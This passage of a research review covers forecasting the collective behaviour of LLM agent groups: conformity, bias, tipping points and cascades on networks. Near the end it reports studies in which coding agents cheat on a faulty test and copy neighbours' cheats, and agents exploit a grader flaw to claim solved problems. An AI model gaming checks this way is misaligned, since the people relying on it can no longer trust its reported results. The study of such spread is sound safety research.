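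This is likely because each agent's moves depend on the other's. If both agents answer defection with defection, a slightly greater tendency to defect can end cooperation for the rest of the game. Agents that keep cooperating from the start may never reach the situations where the format would have made a difference.

Changing the format changes the rules rather than introducing a small error that grows, as with the prompt wording that determined whether agents synchronised. A forecaster could still predict average cooperation fairly well if the format stayed the same.

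Ye and colleagues found more mixed results in a simulated social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Rewriting the personas from bullets into prose hardly affected whether GPT-5.2 agents posted, replied, reposted or stayed silent. But the agents interacted more often with those who held other opinions, and the network ended up clearly less divided into like-minded groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also changed their choices somewhat, but their network ended up almost equally divided with either format. A forecast of the final state can therefore remain accurate even when a change in wording alters individual choices.

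### Messages that steady play

In a committee, messages carry small differences from one agent to the next, but they can also help agents coordinate. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. They tested four models in six contexts, such as business and international relations, and ran 100 games for each combination.

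They averaged cooperation over the 100 games in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measured how far the averages were from it. Messages brought the averages closer to the curve in 20 of the 24 combinations, and the reduction in distance was statistically significant in 17. For Qwen 2.5 in the business context, the typical deviation fell from 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, to less than 0.01.

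In some cases, however, play was less steady with messages than without them. At a temperature of zero, this happened with two of the models in the one context that the researchers labelled "social". It also happened in several cases when the researchers placed 50 agents on a network and limited each message to one word.

However, the average can be smooth even when single games are unpredictable. If half the pairs always cooperated and the other half always defected, the average would be perfectly smooth, but nobody could say how the next pair would behave. The measure can also give predictable games bad scores. At a temperature of zero, repeated games were almost identical, so one game would have been enough to forecast the others. But without messages, two of the models had the worst scores in the study, because their cooperation jumped up and down from round to round. The results are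 good evidence that messages smooth a population's average behaviour, at least in small models, but they provide little evidence about single games.

Jones studied a simple mathematical version of communication by coupling two copies of a chaotic loop, so that each read a mixture of its own output and the other's. In theory, a small difference between the copies shrinks on average when the other copy's share of the mixture is between one half and

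c = ½(1 − e^(−λ))

where λ is the exponent of a single loop. This lower limit is about 5 per cent for an exponent of 0.1 and 18 per cent for 0.44. In the experiments, one pair that started close together synchronised at about the predicted share, while others needed more.

Two synchronised copies of a system can still be chaotic. An observer could predict one copy's state from the other's, but not the state of either much later. If agents that exchange messages behave similarly, their agreement would be weak evidence that their behaviour is easy to forecast.

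### Perturbation tests

These experiments are perturbation tests, in which the researcher changes something that ought not to matter, such as the wording or layout of a prompt, and compares the results. Ecologists use a similar method to find a potential horizon, but usually only on a model of the ecosystem, because they cannot return a real one, such as a lake, to an earlier state. Researchers can restart an actual population of AI agents, as long as the prompts, settings and model versions are still available.

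A useful test begins with exact reruns, which show how much the results vary when nothing is changed. It also needs a comparison without interaction, such as the one-off judgments of Shimao and colleagues or the simple opponents of Ye and colleagues. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell whether the sensitivity comes from the group or from the individual models.

Ye and colleagues propose a standard record for such tests when researchers use agents to simulate a society. Before the test, the researcher states the claim, the changes to try, and what each change must leave the same. After the test, the researcher reports the effects and limits the claim accordingly. The record distinguishes changes that are irrelevant to the claim from changes in real conditions. A result that depends on whether a persona is written in bullets or prose reflects how the simulation was built, while one that depends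 on how many like-minded neighbours the agents have may still hold for networks of that kind.

The number of rewordings tested also matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of all reasonable rewordings would reverse a committee's decision. A test with 20 randomly chosen rewordings would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of these, and reducing that chance to below 5 per cent would take about 60 rewordings.

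## Opinions in groups of language-model agents

A perturbation test measures how sensitive a group is, but forecasting the group's opinion requires a rule for how its members react to one another. The simplest such rule is a response function, which gives the measured probability that an agent makes a particular choice, given the choices of the agents it can see. If every agent sees the whole group, a researcher can measure this function one agent at a time and then calculate where the group will settle.

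### Conventions that no single agent prefers

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents can agree on a convention when nobody organises it. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent in a pair named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. An agent could see only its own last five games, and its prompt did not mention a population. Populations of all four language models tested nevertheless settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents settled about as quickly.

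If the agents had no preferences, each letter should win equally often, but some won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference before play began. The researchers traced this bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 51 per cent of the time on their first move and 49 per cent on their second, neither significantly different from half, but 56 per cent on their third.

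The bias came from how the agents responded to failure. An agent that had failed twice and had just seen its partner play M switched to M 85 per cent of the time. When the partner had played Q instead, the agent switched to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asking an agent with an empty memory which letter it preferred would not have revealed this asymmetry. A useful response function therefore has to cover the situations that agents meet inside the group.

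### Measuring the response function

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a simpler set-up in which the response function depends on a single number. Each of 50 agents holds one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one agent chosen at random sees a list of all the others' opinions and states which opinion it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt does not ask it to agree with anyone. The state of the group is the collective opinion

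m = (number holding A − number holding B) / (total number)

which runs from −1 to +1. The researchers measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m, for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. Almost all the curves had the same S-shape:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. The bias h measures the agent's own leaning, towards A if h is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose β is 1.5, h is zero and 75 per cent of the group hold A, so that m is 0.5. The agent then chooses A with a probability of 82 per cent, which is higher than A's share of the group.

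The S-shape also appeared in groups of 20 to 500 agents, at three temperatures and with five versions of the prompt. But the fitted values of β and h varied somewhat with the prompt, and for some pairs of opinions they varied enough to change the forecast.

### Where the group settles

The average opinion of agents that update when the group is at m is tanh[β(m + h)]. If this is higher than m, the group moves up, and if it is lower, the group moves down. The group can rest only where the two are equal:

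m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use the same equation for magnets. It gives a mean-field forecast, which replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the average behaviour of the population. This replacement introduces almost no error here, because every agent sees the whole population.

The table shows the average opinion of the updating agents when they have no bias.

| Current m | Updating agents at β = 0.8 | Updating agents at β = 1.5 |
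|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.8, as at any β below 1, the updating agents are always more evenly divided than the group, so any majority fades and the group ends near an even split. At β = 1.5 a small majority grows and a unanimous one shrinks slightly, until 93 per cent of the agents hold the same opinion and m is 0.86. Since the agents have no bias, the group can also settle at m = −0.86, with the same share holding the opposite opinion. An even split also satisfies the equation at this β, but the slightest imbalance then grows.

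A forecaster who has measured β therefore knows both possible endpoints before the group starts, but not which one the group will reach. Near an even split, a small lead grows by a factor of about 1.65 per round (one update per agent on average), which is a Lyapunov exponent of 0.5. Near either endpoint the exponent is about −0.6, so differences shrink toward zero.

The first few updates are therefore decisive. The update rule implies that a group of 50 agents that starts out split 30 to 20 will settle on the initial majority's side about 85 per cent of the time. A group of 500 with the same initial 60 per cent majority will almost always do so, because chance matters less in a large group.

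### When agents settle against their own bias

A bias makes one endpoint easier to reach, and a large enough bias removes the other. Two endpoints exist only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 this limit is 0.14. An agent with that much bias would choose its preferred opinion 60 per cent of the time in an evenly split group. At β = 3 the limit is 0.43, and the equivalent figure is 93 per cent. Agents that conform strongly can thus remain on a side that nearly all of them would reject if the group were evenly split.

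De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To test the limit, the researchers used 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the side they were biased against. The limit correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay on that side and for which they would return to the side they favoured.

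For example, Gemma groups that chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always ended up favouring renewable energy, whatever opinions they started with. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved towards self-identification, but almost all groups that started with 90 per cent favouring biological sex classification stayed on that side.

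### How long a majority lasts

A settled group can still change sides by chance. To do so, it has to drift back to an even split against its own pull, which requires many agents to make unlikely choices at about the same time. The chance of this falls exponentially as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues give no formula for the waiting time, but their update rule implies that it grows roughly as

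e^(cN)

where N is the number of agents and c depends on β and h. With no bias and a β of 1.5, c is about 0.115, so every 20 extra agents make the wait about ten times longer. A group of 50 would change sides after several thousand rounds on average, and a group of 100 after about two million.

Adding agents therefore lets us forecast further ahead which side a settled group will be on, whereas in many of the learning games it made play less stable. But the wait depends strongly on β. At β = 1.2, c is only 0.024, and it takes about 95 extra agents to make the wait ten times longer. A bias also shortens the wait on the side the agents dislike. The calculation holds only while β and h stay the same, and a new model or prompt may change them.

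### Committed minorities

Committed agents, which never change their opinion, shift the resting states of the others. If there are enough of them, the resting state on the opposite side disappears and the whole group moves to the committed agents' side. The number needed is a tipping point, a value of some condition at which a small further change moves the population to a different outcome. For unbiased agents with a β of 1.5, the equation gives a tipping point of about one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones.

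The thresholds De Marzo and colleagues observed were close to those predicted on average, though individual cases varied. As the theory also predicted, after the committed agents left, a group with two resting states stayed on its new side, while a group with only one went back. Two groups of identical agents in identical conditions can therefore hold opposite opinions because of their different histories, so a forecaster needs to know a group's current state as well as its response function.

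The critical share varies between groups of agents. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues found values from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and the letter the population had settled on. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports that a model fitted to a population's undisturbed behaviour could forecast, to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the population's average decision after a stubborn minority joined.

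### Agreement that comes from bias

Agents may also agree because they share a bias rather than because they influence one another. Such a group is easy to forecast, since it reaches the same opinion whatever opinions its agents start with, but its agreement is hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid, where each saw whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no" before choosing its own. In three small language models, bias towards one state affected the agents' choices more than their neighbours did. At the lowest temperature, the values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B imply that an agent would choose "yes" about 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours said "no".

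This result may be compatible with the strong conformity in De Marzo and colleagues' groups, although the two seem to conflict. De Nobili's prompt had no topic, so the bias may be little more than a tendency to answer "yes". The models were also small, and De Marzo and colleagues found that smaller models tend to follow the majority less. Both studies separate conformity from bias, and their agents may have had different amounts of each.

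Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a way to tell whether agents converge by averaging one another's views or because they share a bias. The researcher starts groups at different average opinions and checks whether the final average depends on the initial one. If the agents are averaging, a group that starts 10 points higher should end about 10 points higher. If a shared bias determines the result, the starting point should make no difference.

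Yang tested groups of agents from four models, scoring their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. On debatable topics such as remote work, the groups converged on the average of their starting opinions. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agents finished about 46 points below their starting average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash groups stayed where they had started. When asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups converged on the true figure of about 71 per cent from low and high starting points. Whether a group's starting opinions help to forecast its final opinion therefore depends on the topic and the model.

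*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found a similar pull in groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases. The group's confidence in the right answer sometimes rose above any member's starting level, which cannot happen if agents only average their opinions. The paper's model therefore gives each agent a hidden belief that keeps pulling on its opinion. Adding these beliefs greatly improved predictions of new runs for Llama 3.1 70B, but not for Qwen3 32B, and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

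### Measuring the response in the right setting

An agent's response to one neighbour can be a poor guide to its response to a group. When Yang had groups of six discuss a topic in writing, the Claude groups converged and the DeepSeek groups stayed divided, although the agents' responses to a single neighbour would lead a forecaster to expect DeepSeek groups to agree more easily. When a single neighbour's stated opinion rose by 10 points, DeepSeek agents raised their own by 4.3 points and Claude agents by 1.5.

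Yang then measured how far an agent's opinion moved when it read arguments from a whole group that disagreed with it. This predicted the final spread of opinions much better, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. Groups generally ended closer together if their model moved further in the test, but there were exceptions. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, moved readily in the test, but its groups stayed divided.

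### Forecasts over several rounds

In the groups that El and colleagues studied, each agent heard from only some of the others, and the prompt presented its connections as friendly or unfriendly. A mean-field forecast, which includes neither detail, was 54 to 74 per cent accurate for the next round and 55 to 68 per cent accurate over eight rounds from the opening opinions. El and colleagues' formula, which used each agent's actual neighbours, was more accurate in both cases, but its lead was smaller over eight rounds.

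The formula also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On political statements, it was 82 per cent accurate for the next round and 70 per cent over the whole run. The fitted values for El and colleagues' groups fell in the range where majorities or opposing camps build up, which corresponds to a β above 1 in the simpler model.

Itkin used 9,455 of El and colleagues' runs to test whether better predictions of individuals also give better forecasts of the group. Neighbours' opinions, which improved individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test, helped group forecasts less consistently:

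- On new questions, they reduced the error in the group's average opinion by about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to +1.
- When the network was also of a new kind, the reduction was about 0.02 and could have been due to chance.
- Group forecasts improved in 14 of the 16 combinations, but the improvement was statistically clear in only six.

Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations, but on average it did not clearly improve group forecasts.

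Itkin also ran new groups of 16 and 64 agents for up to 12 rounds. For Qwen agents, a model fitted to 12-round runs predicted individual moves much better than one fitted to three-round runs, with a log loss (which penalises confident wrong predictions) of 0.17 instead of 0.28. However, its error in forecasting the group's average opinion over the 12 rounds was higher, at 0.22 instead of 0.17. The difference may be due to chance, since the test used only four questions, but there was no sign that better predictions of individual moves improved the group forecast.

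### Why individual accuracy is not enough

Errors in predicting individual agents can cancel out or add up in a forecast of the group. Suppose a model's predicted probabilities are 10 percentage points too high for half the agents and 10 points too low for the rest. Its forecast of the group average will be exactly right. If a second model's predictions are 3 points too high for every agent, its forecast of the group average will also be 3 points too high, even though it predicts each agent more accurately than the first model. If the second model then uses its own forecast as the starting point for the next round, the error can grow.

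Small errors matter most near a tipping point. Suppose two forecasters estimate β at 0.95 and 1.05 for the same unbiased agents. Their predictions for an individual agent never differ by more than about 2 percentage points, so telling which is better would take a great deal of data. But for the group, the first forecasts an even split and the second a lasting majority of just over two thirds.

There is a mathematical guarantee that links individual accuracy to group accuracy, but it is weak. Itkin shows that the error in a group forecast can be no larger than

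(range of possible values) × √(D/2)

where D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, added up over every agent and every round. A model that gives a probability of 50 per cent when the true one is 52 adds only 0.0008 to D. With 32 agents and eight rounds, however, D reaches 0.2. The group's average opinion, which has a range of 2, could then be wrong by as much as 0.64. This assumes that agents in the same round choose independently, given what has happened so far. If they do not, D is larger still. A more accurate model of individuals lowers this upper limit, but the actual error may still rise, so the only reliable check is to forecast the group and compare the forecast with what happens.

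### Forecasts that start after three rounds

In a final test, Itkin fixed the models and the scoring rules before collecting any data. Groups of 16 and 64 agents discussed 24 new statements for six rounds, and the models forecast the last three. Some forecasts used only the opening opinions, while others also used the first three rounds.

Adding past opinions to the model made no clear difference to forecasts made from the opening opinions alone, for either Gemma or Qwen agents, although earlier tests had suggested that it made forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. When forecasts were made after three observed rounds, adding past opinions reduced the squared error for Qwen by about 12 per cent.

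A much simpler model did far better for Qwen. It ignores neighbours and uses two numbers, the probabilities that an agent will agree with the statement in the next round if it agrees now and if it disagrees now. If these are 95 and 20 per cent, for example, the group moves towards 80 per cent agreement from any starting point. When Itkin fitted this two-state model to the first three rounds of each group, its squared error was 0.0135. A richer model, which used neighbours' opinions and adjusted its baseline to the same three rounds, had an error of 0.144.

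The two-state model probably did better because both its parameters were fitted to the group being forecast. The richer model's estimates of how agents respond came from four older questions, and only its baseline could be adjusted to the new group. The two-state model's advantage did not extend to Gemma, for which the richer model had slightly lower squared error and a second measure showed no clear difference.

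Three rounds is also a short period to forecast. With fixed probabilities, the two-state model has only one equilibrium, so it cannot represent a group that could settle on either side. It may still work well once a group has begun to move towards one side.

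## The spread of posts and habits through agent networks

Mean-field forecasts of a group's opinion are simplest when every agent sees the whole group. On a social network, agents see only the accounts they follow, and some follow many more than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether measurements of single agents can still forecast how far a post will spread. The forecasts worked well only when the measurements included how an agent's response changes with its number of contacts.

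### A thousand agents and four posts

Each network had 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. In two, the links were random, and agents had an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had more than 100. The four posts were short political statements, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights.

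Each run starts with a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called seeds, sharing the post. Any other agent with a contact who has shared it then decides whether to share it too. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and includes the post and the number of accounts the agent follows that support it. The agent answers yes or no. If it declines, it decides again each time another contact shares, with no memory of its earlier answers. Sharing is permanent, so the process, called a cascade, eventually reaches a round with no new sharers and ends. The researchers ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions, from 2 to 26 per cent, for almost every combination of post and network.

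### How one agent responds

The response function here is f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. To measure it, Baumann and Starnini gave the model the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k, then counted the yes answers. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

The probability that one of these agents shares a post depends on more than the fraction m/k of its contacts that have shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared, the fraction was the same, but the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Many theories of cascades assume that only the fraction matters, which is badly wrong for these agents.

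Agents with more contacts needed more of them to share before becoming more likely than not to share themselves. An agent with 20 contacts needed about six or seven, while an agent with 152 needed about 12 to 18.

A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent also shared it 82 per cent of the time for the gun-rights post, 23 per cent for the police post, and 2 per cent for the post "Migration must be stopped".

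### From one decision to a cascade

The forecast first has to allow for repeated chances. An agent with three sharing contacts has decided three times, or fewer if it said yes earlier. The probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the probabilities with one, two and three contacts sharing are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, then F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.69.

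The next step uses a mean-field theory of cascades that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let s be the seed fraction and q the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = s + (1 − s) × A(q)

Here A(q) is the probability that a non-seed agent at the end of a link has shared, if each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. It is the average of F over how many of those contacts have shared and how many contacts the agent has. Agents with more contacts count for more in this average because more links lead to them.

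The forecaster starts with q at zero, calculates the right-hand side, and puts the result back in as the new q until q stops changing. A similar average over all of an agent's contacts then gives the final fraction of agents that have shared the post.

Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have shared. Then A(q), the probability that at least two of the other three contacts have shared, is 3q² − 2q³. The table shows the calculation for two seed fractions.

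| Step | q with 10 per cent seeds | q with 12 per cent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| End | 0.17 | 1.00 |

When 10 per cent of the agents are seeds, the cascade stops after reaching 22 per cent of all agents, but with 12 per cent it reaches all of them. The change from partial to full spread comes at a seed fraction of one ninth, or 11.1 per cent. Baumann and Starnini define the "tipping seed" as the seed fraction at which a cascade reaches half the agents.

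### How well the forecasts fitted

The theory gave the following tipping seeds, in per cent, for the real response functions.

| Post | Random network, two contacts on average | Random network, five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | above 30 | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7 | 13.5 | 9.9 |
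| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

In the runs with language-model agents, the tipping seeds ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on the denser random network and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the network with hubs. Both ranges are close to the ranges the theory predicted. The forecasts of final size were also good on all three networks.

The theory also explains why the gun-rights post behaved differently on the sparse network, where its final size jumped instead of growing smoothly with the seed fraction. Duncan Watts showed in 2002 that even a tiny seed can set off a large cascade if each new sharer recruits, on average, more than one other agent who needs only a single sharing contact. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014), a tutorial, derives this condition from a general response function. On the sparse network, the average number recruited this way was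 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others.

The largest forecast errors were near the tipping points. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the language-model cascades reached half the agents at a seed fraction of about 3 per cent, nearly twice the forecast fraction. Baumann and Starnini attribute such deviations to the networks' limited size, because the theory is exact only for very large networks. The police post also spread slightly more easily than its measured response implied, as did "Migration must be limited" to a lesser extent. The researchers do not explain this, but a small error in the measured response is one possible cause.

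The good fit is not very surprising, because these agents receive only the post, m and k. As the researchers acknowledge, a complete table of f(m, k) therefore fully describes them. Agents that remember earlier posts, have their own personas or respond differently depending on who shared a post would need a much larger table.

This forecasts the final outcome of a short process on a known network, where the agents have no memory and all run the same small model. Because sharing is permanent, the order in which agents decide affects how the sharing unfolds but not the distribution of final outcomes. That makes the final outcome much easier to forecast than if agents could reverse a decision to share.

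Forecasting how far a single post will spread among people is much harder than forecasting the average over many cascades. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) had data on the past success of identical content on Twitter, yet their best model explained less than half the variation in cascade size. In their simulations, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do much better, but even small errors in judging a post's appeal removed much of the advantage.

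### The cost of ignoring the number of contacts

Measuring f(m, k) for every k takes many measurements, so Baumann and Starnini tried two shortcuts. One was to average the response curves for all the values of k in a network and use that average for every agent. With this shortcut, the forecast of final size was wrong by an average of 14 percentage points over the 12 combinations of post and network.

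The shortcut did worst on the network with hubs, where it put the tipping seed at 1 per cent or less instead of 4 to 13 per cent. It gave each number of contacts, k, equal weight in the average, regardless of how many agents had that number. Agents with ten or more contacts therefore received 94 per cent of the weight, although they made up only 11 per cent of the network. These agents are persuaded when a smaller fraction of their contacts share, so the average treated the other agents as easier to persuade than they were. Weighting each value of k by the number of agents that had it reduced the mean error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often links lead to agents with that value reduced the error to about 8.

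The other shortcut was to use the response of an agent with 155 contacts, which resembles a measurement in one large group where everyone sees everyone else. The forecaster predicted that every post would spread through every network from the smallest seed when matching the fraction of contacts who shared it, but that hardly any post would spread beyond its seeds when matching the number. A response function that works well for a fully connected group can therefore be useless for forecasting spread through a network.

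Baumann and Starnini also derived a formula for the error in the forecast size:

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) × δF(m, k)

Here δF is the difference between the true F and the shortcut's F for an agent with m sharing contacts out of k, and the sum covers all combinations of m and k. The weight W is large for combinations that occur often during the cascade. An error in F for agents with 50 sharing contacts hardly matters if the cascade dies out before any agent has that many.

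The formula usually estimated the actual error to within 20 per cent when the two forecasts stayed fairly close. It failed on the network with hubs, where the post reached nearly everyone in one forecast and stopped spreading early in the other.

A factor calculated from the network cannot correct the result from a response function that takes little effort to obtain, because, as the formula shows, two posts can depend on the number of contacts to the same degree overall but differ at the combinations that matter. On the same network, the error for a given amount of this dependence typically varied about twofold between posts.

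### Why forecasts are hardest near a tipping point

The weight W also contains an amplification factor. Suppose that a small error adds one sharer at the end of a link, and that this leads on average to g more links with a sharer at the end. Those lead to g² more, and so on, so the total effect is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

In the example with four contacts, g is 0.32 when 5 per cent of the agents are seeds, and the amplification is about 1.5. The amplification rises to 4 at 10 per cent seeds and to about 14 at 11 per cent, just below the tipping point. At the tipping point, g reaches 1 and the amplification becomes infinite. Near this point, an error in the response function that would be harmless elsewhere can determine whether the forecast is a small cascade or a huge one.

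Chance also matters most close to the jumps, where the standard error of the average cascade size in Baumann and Starnini's runs was as high as 0.04. With 100 runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some cascades must have died out while others spread through most of the network. Few runs would have ended near the average. Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018), in *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*, found this two-peaked pattern in simple models of spreading failures, even with ten million nodes and some way from the tipping point. A forecaster should therefore give the probability of a large cascade as well as the expected size.

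Starting from a single agent adds another kind of uncertainty. Iwai and Sasa (2013) studied a simple disease model in *Intrinsic Unpredictability of Epidemic Outbreaks on Networks*. When the infection rate is 5 per cent above the critical value, one infected individual causes a large outbreak only about 5 per cent of the time, and a larger population does not make the result more certain. If a fixed fraction of a very large population is infected at the start, however, an outbreak is practically certain because the infection has so many chances to take hold.

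Waiting makes it easier to forecast how far something will spread. In *Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks*, Holme and Takaguchi (2014) paused simulated outbreaks at successive moments and restarted each 1,000 times from the same state. Uncertainty about the final size fell roughly exponentially, or faster, as the outbreak went on. A researcher could do the same with AI agents, but each round spent waiting leaves less time to act on the forecast.

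### Cheating that spreads between agents

Habits can spread through a network too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. In Vaid's programming problems, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so a correct program fails it. The instructions forbid writing code just to satisfy the tests and tell agents to report a task they cannot complete.

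Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without a label showing whether it had passed. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In some networks, the honest agents also posted warnings about a faulty test.

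Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters in networks without warnings rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. With warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the end. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions.

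The contrast between 44 and 2 per cent is strong evidence that cheating clusters among neighbours, but 44 per cent is not the probability that a cheating neighbour leads an honest agent to cheat. If an agent began cheating on its own and its neighbours then copied it, it would also count as having cheating neighbours in later rounds. The planted cheater had six neighbours, at most 3 per cent of the 191 agents in each network that Vaid had not planted. Since 11 per cent cheated in the first round, most of the first-round cheaters had not copied the planted one.

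Experiments with smaller teams measure influence more clearly, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of cheats labelled as accepted in their team's record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, whereas most of the political posts needed several contacts to share them. A habit that one example can pass on may spread from a single agent, without a large group to start it.

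### What a forecast of cheating would need

Vaid did not set out to forecast the spread, and the networks ran for too few rounds to show where it would stop. A forecast would need at least three rates: how often agents start misbehaving on their own, how often they adopt the behaviour after seeing it, and how often they stop. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring these separately. In their tests of four models, agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks but in 40 to 95 per cent after receiving a record of unsafe work. Testing agents in isolation would reveal little about how often they adopt misbehaviour they see.

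The starting rate of cheating depends on details a forecaster could easily overlook. Seven per cent of Vaid's agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Seeing honest work could also prompt cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. This effect may explain much of the early cheating in the networks.

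Forecasting the adoption rate would require a response function like f(m, k), measured separately for different problems, models and kinds of feedback. When one of six unlabelled teammates was a cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A label saying that the check had rejected the cheat was less effective. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated.

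Results for one model may not hold for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 adopted another agent's cheat in up to 85 per cent of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent.

The stopping rate matters because an agent can stop cheating, whereas Baumann and Starnini's agents could not take back a post. Memory affects this rate. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A forecaster would therefore need to know when operators start new conversations.

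Hu and colleagues give a formula for whether a rare cheat will spread along a chain of agents that consult earlier submissions:

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of earlier submissions that each agent sees, θ is the probability that it adopts the cheat if exactly one of them contains it, and u is the probability that it passes the check when none contains the cheat. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With five submissions and a θ of 0.1, the cheat would fade on an easy task where agents pass 80 per cent of the time (R = 0.6), but spread among the same agents on a hard task where they pass 30 per cent of the time (R = 1.7).

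If R is 0.9, the share of cheats falls to about a third of its initial level in ten steps. If R is 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times that level. To tell these cases apart, the forecaster has to know θ to within about 10 per cent, which would take many hundreds of trials if θ is about 0.1.

Ten steps may also take very little time. Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After almost an hour, when they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

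## Markets with AI traders and sellers

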